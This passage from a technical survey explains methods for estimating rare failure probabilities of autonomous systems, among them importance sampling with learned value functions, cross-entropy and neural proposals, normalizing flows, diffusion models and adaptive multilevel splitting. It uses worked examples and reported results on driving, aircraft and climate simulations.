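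In a small grid world with a failure probability of about 0.4%, the table version converged on the right answer after about 550 runs, while plain Monte Carlo took 19,000. The larger version then tested a car turning left at a junction, where the true crash probability was 1.7 × 10⁻⁶. After about 1,000 runs, the adversary caused crashes 75% of the time. The estimates from five repetitions averaged 2.8 × 10⁻⁶, with a standard deviation of 2.9 × 10⁻⁶. These estimates give the order of magnitude at best, but plain Monte Carlo would need about 1.8 million runs for a 95% chance of producing even one crash. On a simulated lunar lander that failed 0.13% of the time, plain Monte Carlo was more precise, with a third of the standard deviation.

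Xu and colleagues took their estimate directly from the learned V at the starting state, so any error in V became an error in the estimate. If the tester instead fixes the adversary and then makes new weighted runs, as after any adaptive search, errors in V affect only the estimate's variance, provided the adversary can still produce every failure.

Much of the recent work on learning V comes from chemistry. Du and colleagues train a neural network on short pieces of runs that need not reach either outcome, and one of their methods can reuse runs made under earlier adversaries. They applied it to systems as large as a small protein folding in water, with thousands of atoms. Pigeon, Stoltz and Lelièvre (2026), in *Approximating committor functions*, alternate between learning V and using it as the score function in multilevel splitting, which supplies more runs that reach the target. Their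 method requires only the starting and target states at the outset. Trizio, Rossi and Parrinello (2026), in *Ceci n'est pas un committor, yet it samples like one*, found that a function that takes less computation and only approximates the committor still guided sampling well.

### Errors in the learned V

Kim and Cai (2026), in *Accelerated Markov Chain Monte Carlo Simulation via Neural Network–Driven Importance Sampling*, show how errors in V enter the weights. Let U be the learned approximation, with U = 1 at failure. The products p(s′ | s) U(s′)/U(s) no longer sum to 1 but to some other number n(s), so the adversary has to divide by n(s). The weight of a failing run becomes

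w = U(s₀) × n(s₀) × n(s₁) × … × n(s_{T−1})

If U is exact, every n(s) is 1. Otherwise the weight depends on the route, and small errors multiply along it. Kim and Cai warn that even a slight deviation from the true V can increase the variance drastically. They also train the network to predict the logarithm of V, because V can be too small for a computer to store accurately.

A crude approximation of V(s) can be good enough. *Approximating zero-variance importance sampling in a reliability setting* (L'Ecuyer and Tuffin, 2008) replaces V(s) with the probability of the single likeliest path from s to failure, which a shortest-path algorithm can find. In the five-state chain, this gives 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 for states 1, 2 and 3. The resulting adversary goes up from states 2 and 3 with probability 0.917, close to the ideal 0.91 and 0.901. A single run then has a relative error of only 7%, even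 though the likeliest path's probability is 18% below p.

L'Ecuyer and Tuffin prove that for machines whose parts rarely break and are quickly repaired, the relative error of this method stays bounded as breakdowns become rarer. In one of their examples, with twelve parts of each of three types, the failure probability was 3.9 × 10⁻²⁸. Two established methods estimated it at 1.8 × 10⁻⁴⁰ and 2.9 × 10⁻⁴⁵. An adversary based on three failure paths estimated it at 3.9 × 10⁻²⁸, with a relative variance of about 0.9 per run. When they made breakdowns a hundred times more frequent for most parts, many more paths contributed to the failure probability, and the relative variance rose to about 44,000.

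V can also incorporate engineers' knowledge of the system. In *Adaptive Importance Sampling Based on Fault Tree Analysis*, Chennetier, Chraibi and colleagues studied a cooling pool for spent nuclear fuel, which fails only if certain combinations of generators, heat exchangers and water sources break down. They wrote V as an adjustable formula based on those combinations and fitted it to simulated runs, which greatly reduced the variance.

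The most dangerous error is setting V to zero where failure is possible, which violates the support condition. If the learner has seen no failures from state 1 of the chain and sets V(1) to zero, the adversary never goes down from state 2, and the estimates average 0.00110 instead of 0.00122. The algorithms of Ahamed and Xu prevent this by enforcing a minimum probability.

### Partial control

The ideal formula assumes that the adversary can choose the next state. In practice it usually sets a disturbance x, and the simulator may add randomness of its own. Corso and colleagues use the formula

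q*(x | s) = p(x | s) × Q(s, x)/V(s)

where Q(s, x) is the chance of failure after disturbance x in state s. They derive it on the assumption that x fully determines the next state. If it does not, the weights no longer telescope, and each step leaves behind a factor of V(s′)/Q(s, x). This is the chance of failure in the state the run actually reached, divided by the chance expected when the adversary chose x.

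Suppose the tester of the five-state chain can control every move except those from state 3, where the agent still goes up with probability 0.1. The best possible adversary then has a relative variance of 7.2 per run, so a 10% relative error takes about 720 runs, compared with one run under full control. Learning V more accurately cannot reduce that number. In general, the best adversary under partial control must also account for random variation later in the run, so it weights each disturbance's probability by the root mean square of the estimate that the rest of the run would give, instead of by the mean, Q(s, x).

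*Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (Frank, Mannor and Precup, 2008) considers a simulator in which the tester can adjust only the probability that a rare event, such as a broken network link, occurs at each step. The paper estimates long-run reward instead of failure probability, using *temporal-difference learning*, which updates the value of each state from the value of the next one. The best probability equals the rare event's share of the state's value, so if 30% of the value comes from the rare event, it should happen 30% of the time. This generally cannot bring the variance to zero, because the tester cannot change the relative odds of the ordinary moves.

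It can come close, however. In random test problems where the rare event had a probability of 0.001, this method learned almost exactly as fast as that of Ahamed and colleagues, which could change every probability. Ordinary temporal-difference learning did worse than both, even with 2,300 times as many steps. In a simulated telecommunications network linking ten cities, the algorithm raised the failure rate of each link from once every four years to about once every 54 days, and its estimates settled much sooner than the ordinary method's.

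## How are good proposal distributions learned?

The ideal adversary samples the failure distribution exactly. A tester who cannot build it can choose a family of simpler proposals with adjustable parameters, written θ, and look for the member closest to the failure distribution. In the gust example, the family might be all proposals that add the same push δ to every gust. Fitting θ requires examples of failures, which the nominal model almost never produces. The *cross-entropy method*, introduced by Reuven Rubinstein, starts with an easier definition of failure and tightens it as the proposal improves. Each round has five steps:

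1. Run the agent N times under the current proposal, which in the first round is the nominal model.
2. Rank the runs by their score.
3. Set a temporary failure threshold that only the fraction ρ of runs closest to failure have passed. If this would be stricter than the real threshold, use the real one.
4. Refit θ to the runs past the threshold by maximum likelihood, counting each run in proportion to its importance weight.
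5. Repeat until a round has used the real threshold.

O'Kelly and colleagues found values of ρ between 1% and 20% practical. The method needs a graded score because it can't rank samples by pass or fail alone. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) faced this problem in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, where a neural network either detects a runway or misses it. They fitted a Gaussian process to predict the chance of a miss from the glide angle and distance to the runway, then used its predictions to estimate the failure probability. This approach is practical when there are only a few inputs.

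### Why the refit uses weights

The refit minimises the *forward KL divergence* from the failure distribution q\* to the proposal q_θ:

KL(q\* ‖ q_θ) = average over failing trajectories of [log q\*(τ) − log q_θ(τ)]

The first term does not depend on θ, so the best θ is the one that maximises the average of log q_θ(τ) over failing trajectories. The tester has runs from the current proposal q_k instead, and importance weights convert one average into the other:

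average over failures of log q_θ(τ) = (1/p) × average under q_k of F(τ) w(τ) log q_θ(τ)

Here w(τ) is p(τ)/q_k(τ). The unknown p is a constant factor, so it does not affect which θ is best. What remains is a weighted log-likelihood. For gusts with a common push and a standard deviation of 1, log q_θ(τ) is a constant minus half the sum of (x_t − δ)². Setting its weighted derivative to zero gives

δ = Σ wᵢ x̄ᵢ / Σ wᵢ

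where the sums run over the failing runs and x̄ᵢ is the average gust in run i.

The control problem in the previous section used the reverse divergence, which averages over the adversary's runs. This divergence is only log 2 for an adversary that copies one of two equally likely failure modes perfectly and ignores the other. The forward divergence is infinite if the proposal gives any failing trajectories zero probability, so it favours proposals that cover every failure. In practice, though, the tester estimates the forward divergence from the current proposal's runs, and a failure mode missing from those runs has no influence on the fit.

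### Working through the gust example

Suppose each round has 1,000 runs and ρ is 10%. The first round samples from the nominal model, so all weights are 1. A tenth of the runs end with a sum above 5.73, which becomes the temporary limit. The average gust in those hundred or so runs is about 0.39, which becomes the new push.

| Round | Push during the round | Limit used for the sum | Runs past the limit | Refitted push |
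|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5.73 | 10% | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 13.58 | 10% | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 19.07 (the real limit) | 17% | 1.00 |

These values are for very large rounds, and 1,000 runs would give slightly different ones. In the second round, a run that only just passes the limit has a weight of 0.023, and the weight is about six times smaller for a run one standard deviation further. Without the weights, the second refit would give 0.78 instead of 0.74. Further unweighted refits would keep raising the push, because the runs past the limit always have a higher average than the proposal that produced them. The weighted refit stays at 1.00 however often the tester repeats it.

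With a push of 1.00, 58% of runs fail, and about 480 fresh runs give a relative error of 10%, the same number as with the push of 0.954 calculated earlier. The whole procedure takes about 3,500 runs, compared with 10 million for plain Monte Carlo.

### Fitting the spread as well as the mean

A more flexible proposal can be less safe. Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026) prove in *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* that fitting both the mean and the covariance of a Gaussian proposal by forward KL gives it exactly the mean and covariance of the failing disturbances. These disturbances can be tightly bunched. In the gust example, most failing sums lie just past the limit, and their variance is about 4% of the variance of ordinary sums. A Gaussian with such a small variance has tails so thin that the weights of extreme failures grow without bound, and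 the estimate has infinite variance.

A Gaussian proposal with less than half the nominal variance can make the mean squared importance weight infinite. This mean depends on the integral of p(x)²/q(x) over the failures, where p is the nominal density and q is the proposal density. For a standard normal p, the numerator falls like exp(−x²), while a normal q with variance σ² falls like exp(−x²/(2σ²)). If σ² is below one half, q falls faster and the ratio grows without bound. Lorek and colleagues extend this condition to mixtures of Gaussians by keeping the covariance of every component above half the nominal covariance. They leave out the importance weights while the search approaches the failure region, then restore them for the final fit.

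Their condition makes the variance finite but not necessarily small. The push of 2 in the earlier table satisfies it and still needs 21 million runs.

### An early test on highway driving

O'Kelly and colleagues applied the cross-entropy method to a simulated two-kilometre stretch of motorway with six vehicles, one of them driven by the policy under test. The proposal changed the distributions of about 500 random quantities, all drawn before the run began, including the vehicles' starting positions and speeds and 404 weights of the neural network that drove the other cars. To keep the importance weights numerically stable and the drivers realistic, O'Kelly and colleagues let the mean of each network weight shift by at most 0.01. Under the learned proposal, the other vehicles boxed in the tested car, and those behind it drove about 20% faster.

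They reported that this made testing 2 to 20 times faster than plain Monte Carlo. That figure is the ratio of dangerous events per run, and it excludes the runs spent on learning. For a policy that used laser sensors, learning took 100 rounds of 5,000 runs. Another 100,000 runs gave an estimate of 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ for the probability of a time to collision below 0.14 seconds, with a standard error of 0.9 × 10⁻⁵. With plain Monte Carlo, 1.3 million runs gave a standard error of 0.31 × 10⁻⁵, which implies about 0.46 × 10⁻⁵ for 600,000 runs, the total used for learning and estimation. Plain Monte Carlo would therefore have had about half the standard error for the same number of runs.

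The method did better on a policy that used camera images and was 15 times slower to simulate. Learning took only 20,000 runs, and the next 50,000 gave about one-sixth the variance of 50,000 plain runs. Counting the learning runs reduces the advantage to a factor of between four and five.

### Proposals that react to the state

Corso and colleagues used a neural network that takes the current state and outputs a distribution for the next disturbance, q_θ(x | s), so that the proposal can respond to what happens during a run, unlike one fixed beforehand. The log-probability of a whole run is the sum of log q_θ(x_t | s_t) over the steps, plus terms that do not involve θ. Training raises the log-probability of every disturbance in a failing run, in proportion to the run's weight. This update closely resembles *policy gradient* reinforcement learning, with the weight in place of the reward, so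 they called the method policy gradient adaptive importance sampling, or PG-AIS. Like the cross-entropy method, it starts with an easier failure threshold and tightens it.

Their second method, value-based adaptive importance sampling (VB-AIS), learns an approximation to Q(s, x), the probability of failure after disturbance x in state s. It then trains the network to match the ideal adversary's formula.

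Corso and colleagues tested both methods on the inverted pendulum, which falls left or right about equally often and fails in about 2 of every 100,000 runs. Each estimate used 50,000 runs. With normally distributed disturbances and a single Gaussian proposal, the PG-AIS estimates were about 51% too low, because the proposal usually found falls in only one direction. With two proposals, each retrained on the runs it explained best, the mean absolute error fell to 10%. VB-AIS still had an error of 30% with two proposals, possibly because each proposal covered both directions. Yang and colleagues warn of a similar concentration on easily found failures when the agent is a language model. Corso and colleagues also report that in early trials both methods failed when each step had many disturbance variables.

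In PG-AIS, a few runs with very large weights can dominate the training. State-dependent Proposal Adaptive Importance Sampling (SPAIS), from Delecki and colleagues, instead keeps a set of trajectories and, in each round, draws one new candidate for each from the current proposal. A Metropolis step then randomly accepts or rejects each candidate, with a probability based on the weights, and accepted candidates replace the old trajectories. The network trains on the resulting set, counting every trajectory equally.

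If the set had to consist of failures, the rule would reject almost every early candidate. During training, SPAIS therefore replaces the failure indicator, which jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, with a steep but smooth curve, so a near miss counts for more than a run that was never in danger. The final estimate still uses the real failure indicator and the exact weights.

Delecki and colleagues compared the methods on four systems, with ten trials of 50,000 runs each. The last four columns show the mean absolute error divided by the reference failure probability.

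| System | Failure probability | Steps | Disturbance variables per step | Plain Monte Carlo | Cross-entropy | PG-AIS | SPAIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 20 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| Car at a crosswalk | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 5 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 40 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.91 | 0.18 |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 200 | 6 | 0.74 | 1.13 | 0.94 | 0.09 |

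In the F-16 test, the disturbances are errors in the aircraft's measured orientation and rotation. SPAIS learned to increase the error in the roll angle just before the autopilot pulled up, which delayed the manoeuvre. The cross-entropy version applied the same distribution at every step, so it could not time its errors.

With only ten trials, plain Monte Carlo's average error of 0.74 was partly bad luck, since it should be about 0.44 for 50,000 runs and this failure probability. The SPAIS result is still a large improvement on 0.44, because plain Monte Carlo would need about 1.2 million runs to reach an average error of 0.09. The reference values are also uncertain. They come from 10 million plain Monte Carlo runs, which for the pendulum gives about 200 failures and a relative error of 7%. The comparison therefore can't reliably measure errors as small as 0.06 for the pendulum.

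SPAIS achieved this with one Gaussian per state and at most six disturbance variables per step. Its results do not show how it would perform on a camera image, where every pixel may be noisy, or on failures a thousand times rarer.

### Using the runs made during learning

SPAIS bases its estimate on all 50,000 runs, including those it made before it had learned much. An average over batches is unbiased, even though each batch's proposal depends on earlier results, if every proposal satisfies the support condition and the tester chose in advance how much each batch counts. Once the earlier batches are finished, the next proposal is a fixed distribution, so the new batch gives an estimate that averages to p. This is true after every possible history, so it is true overall, and averaging the batches preserves it. *Asymptotic optimality of adaptive importance sampling* (2018) gives a formal proof.

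The proof holds only if each run keeps the weight computed under the proposal that generated it, so it does not cover deterministic mixture weights applied across rounds.

*The square root rule for adaptive importance sampling* (2019) points out that the batch errors are uncorrelated, so the variance of the pooled estimate has no covariance terms. It recommends weighting batch k in proportion to √k, because later proposals are usually better.

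Pooling can still make the estimate much worse. If the tester in the gust example averages the estimates from the three learning rounds and a final batch of 1,000 runs with a push of 1.00, the relative error is about 250%, compared with 7% for the final batch alone. The first round used the nominal model and has a 99% chance of containing no failures, in which case the pooled estimate is typically about a quarter too low. If the first round does contain a failure, the pooled estimate is about 26 times too high. These errors balance only over many repetitions, which doesn't help a tester who runs the test once. Weighting the kth batch by √k only reduces the relative error to about 160%. Averaging just the last two batches gives 6%, slightly better than using the last one alone.

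### Stopping when the result looks good

The proof also assumes that the number of batches does not depend on the results. If a tester runs plain Monte Carlo until the first failure and reports one divided by the number of runs, the average estimate is p × ln(1/p)/(1 − p), which is 11.5 times the true rate when p is 10⁻⁵. The estimate is far above p when the first failure comes early, and late failures can't offset this because no estimate falls below zero.

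The bias can also be downward. Suppose one batch gives an unbiased, normally distributed estimate of the failure rate p with a relative error of 50%, and p equals the required safety limit. The tester accepts the estimate if it is below the limit, and otherwise runs a second batch and averages the two. The reported values are about 10% too low on average, because the second batch tends to pull high estimates down, while low estimates are accepted without one.

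Rules that stop when the estimated error is small have a similar problem. Until a run with a large weight turns up, the estimate and its estimated error both tend to be too low, so such a rule is likely to stop too early. *A principled stopping rule for importance sampling* (Agarwal, Vats and Elvira, 2021) offers a rule of this kind whose guarantees hold in the limit of many samples. In numerical tests, *Stopping Rules for Monte Carlo Methods* (2025) found that when samples have heavy tails, as importance weights often do, confidence intervals can contain the true value much less often than they should.

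Making new runs with a fixed proposal also removes the bias from stopping, provided the tester chooses the number of new runs in advance. O'Kelly and colleagues worked this way. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* instead uses the same expensive simulations for learning and for the estimate, which saves runs but loses this protection against bias.

### Normalizing flows and diffusion models

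Gaussians fit curved or divided failure regions poorly. A *normalizing flow* is a neural network that turns samples from a simple distribution into samples from a complicated one through reversible steps. Because each step is reversible and has a known effect on volume, the tester can compute the exact probability density of any output, and therefore its exact importance weight.

*Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (Helal and Elvira, 2026) passes several Gaussians through one shared flow. During training, a penalty discourages the Gaussians from overlapping, and some samples come from a broad distribution that may reach undiscovered failures. The estimate then uses 2,000 fresh samples. On a test formula with 100 inputs and a failure probability of 3.4 × 10⁻⁷, the estimates varied by 6% between repetitions. Each estimate took about 72,000 evaluations, including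 training, while plain Monte Carlo would need about 800 million for the same precision. With 300 inputs, the variation was 13%.

In Helal and Elvira's tests of their method, the number of Gaussians mattered more than the number of samples. On a problem with four separate failure regions, the error was 49% with two Gaussians and 2% with four. Taking ten times as many samples per training step reduced the two-Gaussian error only to 38%. The tests used fixed formulas, not agents that act step by step.

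A *diffusion model* starts from random noise and removes it over many steps. In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) trained one to generate complete disturbance sequences, tightening the failure threshold between rounds. On a simulated lunar lander with 400 disturbance variables and a failure probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁷, 67% of the generated sequences caused failures, and the sequences covered 88% of the range of true failures. Adaptive stress testing caused failures in 91% of runs but covered only 3% of the range, and the cross-entropy method found no failures. In an F-16 test with 1,200 variables, the diffusion model covered 98% of the range.

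*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports 80% coverage in a driving test. Its model missed a few very rare failures in which vehicles made unusual sideways movements.

A diffusion model can reach the same output through many different sequences of denoising steps, so its probability density is hard to compute. Without the density, its samples can't be given the importance weights needed to estimate a failure rate. *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Subedi, Reichelt and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by weighting the denoising steps instead of the output. The method steers each step of a trained diffusion model towards the rare event. Both the original step and the steered one are Gaussian, so the ratio of their densities is easy to compute, and the product of these ratios corrects for the steering. When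 the weights become too uneven, the method copies heavily weighted samples and drops lightly weighted ones.

They applied this to a diffusion model of the climate, estimating the probability of extreme heat combined with drought in the Pacific Northwest. For events with probabilities between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁵, the method was 9 to 1,413 times faster than plain Monte Carlo. The estimate is unbiased for the event's probability under the diffusion model, which may differ from its real probability. A tester could use the same weights if the nominal model of disturbances were a diffusion model, for example one trained on recorded traffic.

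## How does multilevel splitting reach rare failures without changing the odds?

Importance sampling needs the probability of every disturbance, which is hard to compute for some nominal models, such as diffusion models. Multilevel splitting avoids this problem by drawing every disturbance from the nominal model. The tester copies the runs that have come closest to failing, continues each copy with fresh disturbances, and corrects for the copying when counting failures.

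*Multistability and rare spontaneous transitions in barotropic β-plane turbulence* (2020) traces multilevel splitting to unpublished work by John von Neumann during the Manhattan Project. Herman Kahn and Theodore Harris wrote about it in a 1951 paper on particle transmission. A simulated particle rarely crosses a thick shield, so the simulation replaces each particle that gets deeper with several copies, each counting as a fraction of the original. The method was largely forgotten until the 1990s, when chemists and network engineers took it up.

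### A product of ordinary probabilities

Choose a series of levels L₁ to L_K of the score function, the last of which is failure itself. If a run can't fail without passing every level, then

p = P(pass L₁) × P(pass L₂, having passed L₁) × … × P(pass L_K, having passed L_{K−1})

Five levels that each let through a tenth of the runs give p = 10⁻⁵, and a probability of 0.1 is easy to estimate. López and Azarbahram (2026), in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks*, describe a simple version with fixed levels:

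1. Start N runs under the nominal model. Stop each one when it passes L₁ or ends, and save the complete state of those that pass.
2. Record the fraction that passed.
3. Draw N starting points at random from the saved states, with repeats, and continue each with fresh disturbances until it passes the next level or ends.
4. Repeat up to the last level, then multiply the fractions.

In the five-state chain, the agent starts at state 1 and fails at state 4, and the levels are states 2, 3 and 4. The probability of reaching the next level before dropping to state 0 is 0.1 from state 1, 0.1099 from state 2 and 0.1110 from state 3. The product of these probabilities is 0.00122, the correct failure probability.

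As in plain Monte Carlo, each fraction has a relative variance of (1 − p_k)/(p_k N), where p_k is the chance of passing level k and N is the number of runs per level. When independent estimates are multiplied, their relative variances approximately add. Five levels, each with a 0.1 chance of passing, therefore give a relative variance of about 5 × 9/N, or 45/N. Achieving a relative error of 10% requires about 4,500 runs per level, or 22,500 in all, and each run covers only part of a trajectory.

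The same formula shows how the number of levels affects the cost when p is 10⁻⁵.

| Levels | Chance of passing each | Partial runs for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain Monte Carlo) | 0.00001 | 10 million |
| 2 | 0.0032 | 126,000 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 22,500 |
| 7 | 0.19 | 20,500 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 31,000 |

Any number of levels from five to ten works about equally well. The figure for 20 levels overstates the computation needed, because runs between closely spaced levels are shorter. López and Azarbahram call the formula an engineering approximation because it treats the levels as independent. Many of the runs at a late level actually descend from the same few ancestors.

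### RESTART

Another scheme replaces every run that passes a level with a fixed number of copies, say ten. A failure reached after four splits counts as 1/10,000 of a failure. The number of runs stays steady if a tenth of the copies pass each level. It doubles at every level if a fifth pass and halves if a twentieth pass.

Most copies never fail. *Splitting Algorithms for Rare Events of Semimartingale Reflecting Brownian motions* (2019) points out that even copies made close to the rare event usually drift back to ordinary states, and that simulating their return takes much of the computing time. RESTART ("repetitive simulation trials after reaching threshold") reduces this waste by ending a copy once it falls below the level where it was created, while the original run continues and represents the whole group. According to *The Barrier Method* (2010), RESTART was designed for queues. It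 suits questions about long-run behaviour, such as how often a buffer overflows, because the original run never has to stop.

### Letting the runs set the levels

Fixed levels have to be placed well. If two are too far apart, no run may get from one to the next, and the estimate is zero. Cérou and Guyader (2007), in *Adaptive Particle Techniques and Rare Event Estimation*, note that the tester may not know the system well enough to place them. Their *adaptive multilevel splitting* uses the runs themselves to set the levels. In its simplest form, the tester proceeds as follows:

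1. Run N trajectories under the nominal model and record the highest score each one reaches.
2. Find the lowest of these N maxima, Z, and discard the run that produced it.
3. Pick one of the surviving runs at random and copy it up to the moment its score first exceeded Z.
4. Continue the copy to the end with fresh disturbances and record its highest score.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when all N runs have passed the final level.

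Each discard removes 1/N of the population, so after J discards the estimate is

estimate of p = (1 − 1/N)^J × (fraction of the final N runs that fail)

The last factor is 1 if passing the final level always means failure. In the gust example, with the running sum as the score, the factor is about 0.8 because roughly a fifth of the runs that pass 19.07 drop back below it before the end.

Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014), in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, derive the error by assuming that each replacement is an independent draw from all the runs that exceed Z. They measure a run's progress by −ln of the probability of exceeding its highest score. On this scale, progress follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and failure lies at ln(1/p), which is 11.5 for p = 10⁻⁵. The lowest of N such values averages 1/N. Exponential variables are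 memoryless, so after the lowest run is replaced, the distances of all N runs beyond Z are again N independent exponential variables. Each discard therefore raises the level by 1/N on average, and J follows a Poisson distribution with mean N ln(1/p).

Averaging (1 − 1/N)^J over that distribution gives exactly p, so the estimator is unbiased. The same calculation for the square gives

relative variance = p^(−1/N) − 1 ≈ ln(1/p)/N

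For p = 10⁻⁵, the squared relative error is 11.5/N, so a relative error of 10% takes about 1,150 initial runs and some 13,000 partial reruns. At the truck simulator's 47 seconds a run, that is less than eight days, compared with 15 years for plain Monte Carlo. For p = 10⁻⁹, the same precision takes about 2,100 initial runs and 43,000 reruns, while plain Monte Carlo needs 10¹¹ runs. In the gust example, importance sampling with a well-chosen push still needs far fewer runs (480), but someone has to find that push first.

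Discarding one run at a time leaves most of a cluster idle. The tester can instead discard the k lowest runs together and simulate their replacements in parallel. Bréhier and colleagues show that with many runs this hardly changes the total computation, although k = 1 remains slightly better.

### Why copying does not bias the estimate

In practice, a copy is not an independent draw, because it shares its past with its parent. Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2015), in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms*, proved that the estimate still averages to p for any score function, any number of runs and any number discarded each time.

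The choice of Z depends only on what each surviving run did until it first exceeded Z. It does not constrain what the run does afterwards, so a new continuation from that point is as good a sample as the original. If the tester discards K of the N runs, every survivor is equally likely to be copied, and the factor (N − K)/N offsets the extra copies. Each round therefore leaves the expected final estimate unchanged. A sequence with this property is called a *martingale*, and a theorem about martingales extends the result to a random number of rounds.

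The proof requires care with ties. A copy begins at the state where its parent first exceeded Z. If that was also the parent's highest point and the copy gets no higher, both runs have the same maximum. When this maximum is the lowest among the current runs, the tester must discard all the runs that share it and copy only runs that went strictly higher. If all N runs tie, the estimate is zero, and the tester must include that zero in any average over repeated experiments.

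Multilevel splitting can badly underestimate a probability if it discards only one run at a time, even when several tie. Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues tested this faulty version on a simulated drifting random walk that reaches its upper barrier before its lower one with probability 3.6 × 10⁻⁴. Its estimates averaged 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ over six million repetitions. When they reduced the noise so that the true probability was 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰, it gave 1.4 × 10⁻¹², 86 times too low. They used large time steps to make the error visible, and it shrinks as the steps get smaller.

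Ties are especially common in runs of fixed length. In the gust example, about 40% of the runs that pass 19.07 do so on the last gust. A copy made at that point has no gusts left to draw, so it duplicates its parent.

*Subset simulation*, which *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) treats as another name for the adaptive method, usually varies its copies by altering the whole set of disturbances with Markov chain moves instead of restarting a run partway through. This version has a small bias when the levels are adaptive, because the copies still resemble their parents after a few moves. A quantile calculated from such similar runs is not correct on average, although the fraction of them past a fixed level is. More moves per copy reduce the bias. A larger N also reduces it, because the levels then settle close to fixed values.

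### What makes a good score

The variance of splitting depends mainly on the score, and the best score is the failure value function V(s). Because V equals the average of its future values, a run that starts at V = p and continues until V hits z or 0 will reach z with probability p/z. This holds exactly if V changes smoothly and approximately if it moves in small jumps. Levels at V = 10⁻⁴, 10⁻³, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 therefore give the five factors of 0.1. All runs that have just reached a level are equally likely to fail, so it doesn't matter which one the tester copies.

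Splitting uses V only to rank runs, so any score that rises whenever V rises selects the same runs. The tester therefore doesn't need the actual values of V, whereas an importance-sampling adversary does. But even with a perfect V, the splitting estimate has a relative variance of about ln(1/p)/N, while the ideal adversary's estimate has zero variance.

Using the running sum as the score in the gust example ignores the time left. The table shows the chance of failure for an aircraft whose gusts have so far added up to 10.

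| Gusts so far | Chance of failure from a sum of 10 |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0096 |
| 10 | 0.0021 |
| 15 | 0.000025 |
| 19 | 6 × 10⁻²⁰ |

Splitting on the running sum treats these four states as equally promising, though copies of the last one are almost certainly wasted. Subtracting 19.07 from the sum and dividing the result by the square root of the number of gusts left gives a score that ranks states exactly as V does.

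A score that mixes harmless and dangerous states can be much worse. Suppose a tester scores a car by its distance to the nearest vehicle. In 10% of runs the car comes within two metres of another in a traffic jam, where the chance of a crash is one in a million. In 0.01% of runs it gets that close at high speed, where the chance is one in ten. The failure probability is about 10⁻⁵, almost all of it from the fast runs. If the tester starts with 1,000 runs, about 100 reach the two-metre level, and there is a 90% chance that none of them is fast. All later copies then come from traffic-jam runs, and the estimate is likely to be around 10⁻⁷, a hundred times too low. If one fast run does reach the level, the estimate is about ten times too high. Getting the relative error down to 10% takes over a million initial runs, so splitting reduces the number of runs by at most a factor of ten compared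 with plain simulation. Time to collision would be a better score because it separates the two cases.

Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues found the same effect in a system where the rare event was a particle moving from one valley to another, through either an upper or a lower channel, with a probability of around 10⁻¹⁰. They tried three scores and repeated the experiment six million times with each, using 100 runs per experiment. When the score was the distance from the start, leaving out the 100 largest estimates lowered the average from 6.2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 5.6 × 10⁻¹¹. When it was closeness to the target, leaving out the 100 largest lowered the average from 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 1.3 × 10⁻¹¹. With that score, 100 experiments out of six million supplied 90% of the average, so a tester who ran only a few would almost certainly have reported a value far too low.

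Splitting is unbiased with any score, so a recommended check is to compare the results from several scores. If the confidence intervals don't overlap, the tester needs more repetitions. If they do overlap, that doesn't prove there were enough, since two scores can miss the same route to failure.

Simonnet and Rolland report in *Computing rare events* that the choice of score becomes critical when the system has more than one dimension and the noise is weak. For some queueing systems, mathematicians can derive a suitable score from the rate at which the failure probability shrinks as failures become rarer. *Splitting Algorithms for Rare Events of Semimartingale Reflecting Brownian motions* uses a *subsolution*, a function that never overstates how unlikely failure is from a given state. Splitting at equal steps of this function keeps the number of copies under control. A function that overstates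 the rarity of some states would cause too many splits on the way to them, and the number of copies could grow exponentially.

Few driving or flight simulators are simple enough for such a derivation. The tester can instead learn V from earlier runs, as Pigeon and colleagues do for molecules. When the score is slow to compute, the tester can run the splitting on a faster approximation with known error bounds, as Cérou, Héas and Rousset (2023) do in *Adaptive Reduced Multilevel Splitting*.

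### Failures that give no warning

If each run is scored only as a pass or a fail, splitting reduces to plain Monte Carlo. All the passing runs tie for the lowest score, so the tester discards them together, and the estimate is the fraction of the initial runs that failed.

Even when the outcome is binary, some of the states before it may be more dangerous than others. López and Azarbahram divide the failure of a wireless network into levels, from normal operation through degraded service to a failure to recover in time. For a neural network that either detects a runway or misses it, the score might be its confidence in the detection. But if the failure comes from a single disturbance with a probability of 10⁻⁵, such as the sudden loss of every sensor, there is no intermediate state from which to restart. Importance sampling handles that case easily by sampling the disturbance more often.

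### Splitting applied to a driving system

In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) tested OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system sold for ordinary cars that interprets camera images with neural networks. Each simulation placed it on a highway with five other vehicles for up to ten seconds. The weather, the starting positions and speeds, and the behaviour of the other drivers were random. Each run was scored by its shortest time to collision and failed if this fell below 0.1 seconds. Norden and colleagues treated each simulation as a function of inputs chosen before it began, so they varied the copies by changing those inputs with Markov chain moves instead of restarting the runs midway.

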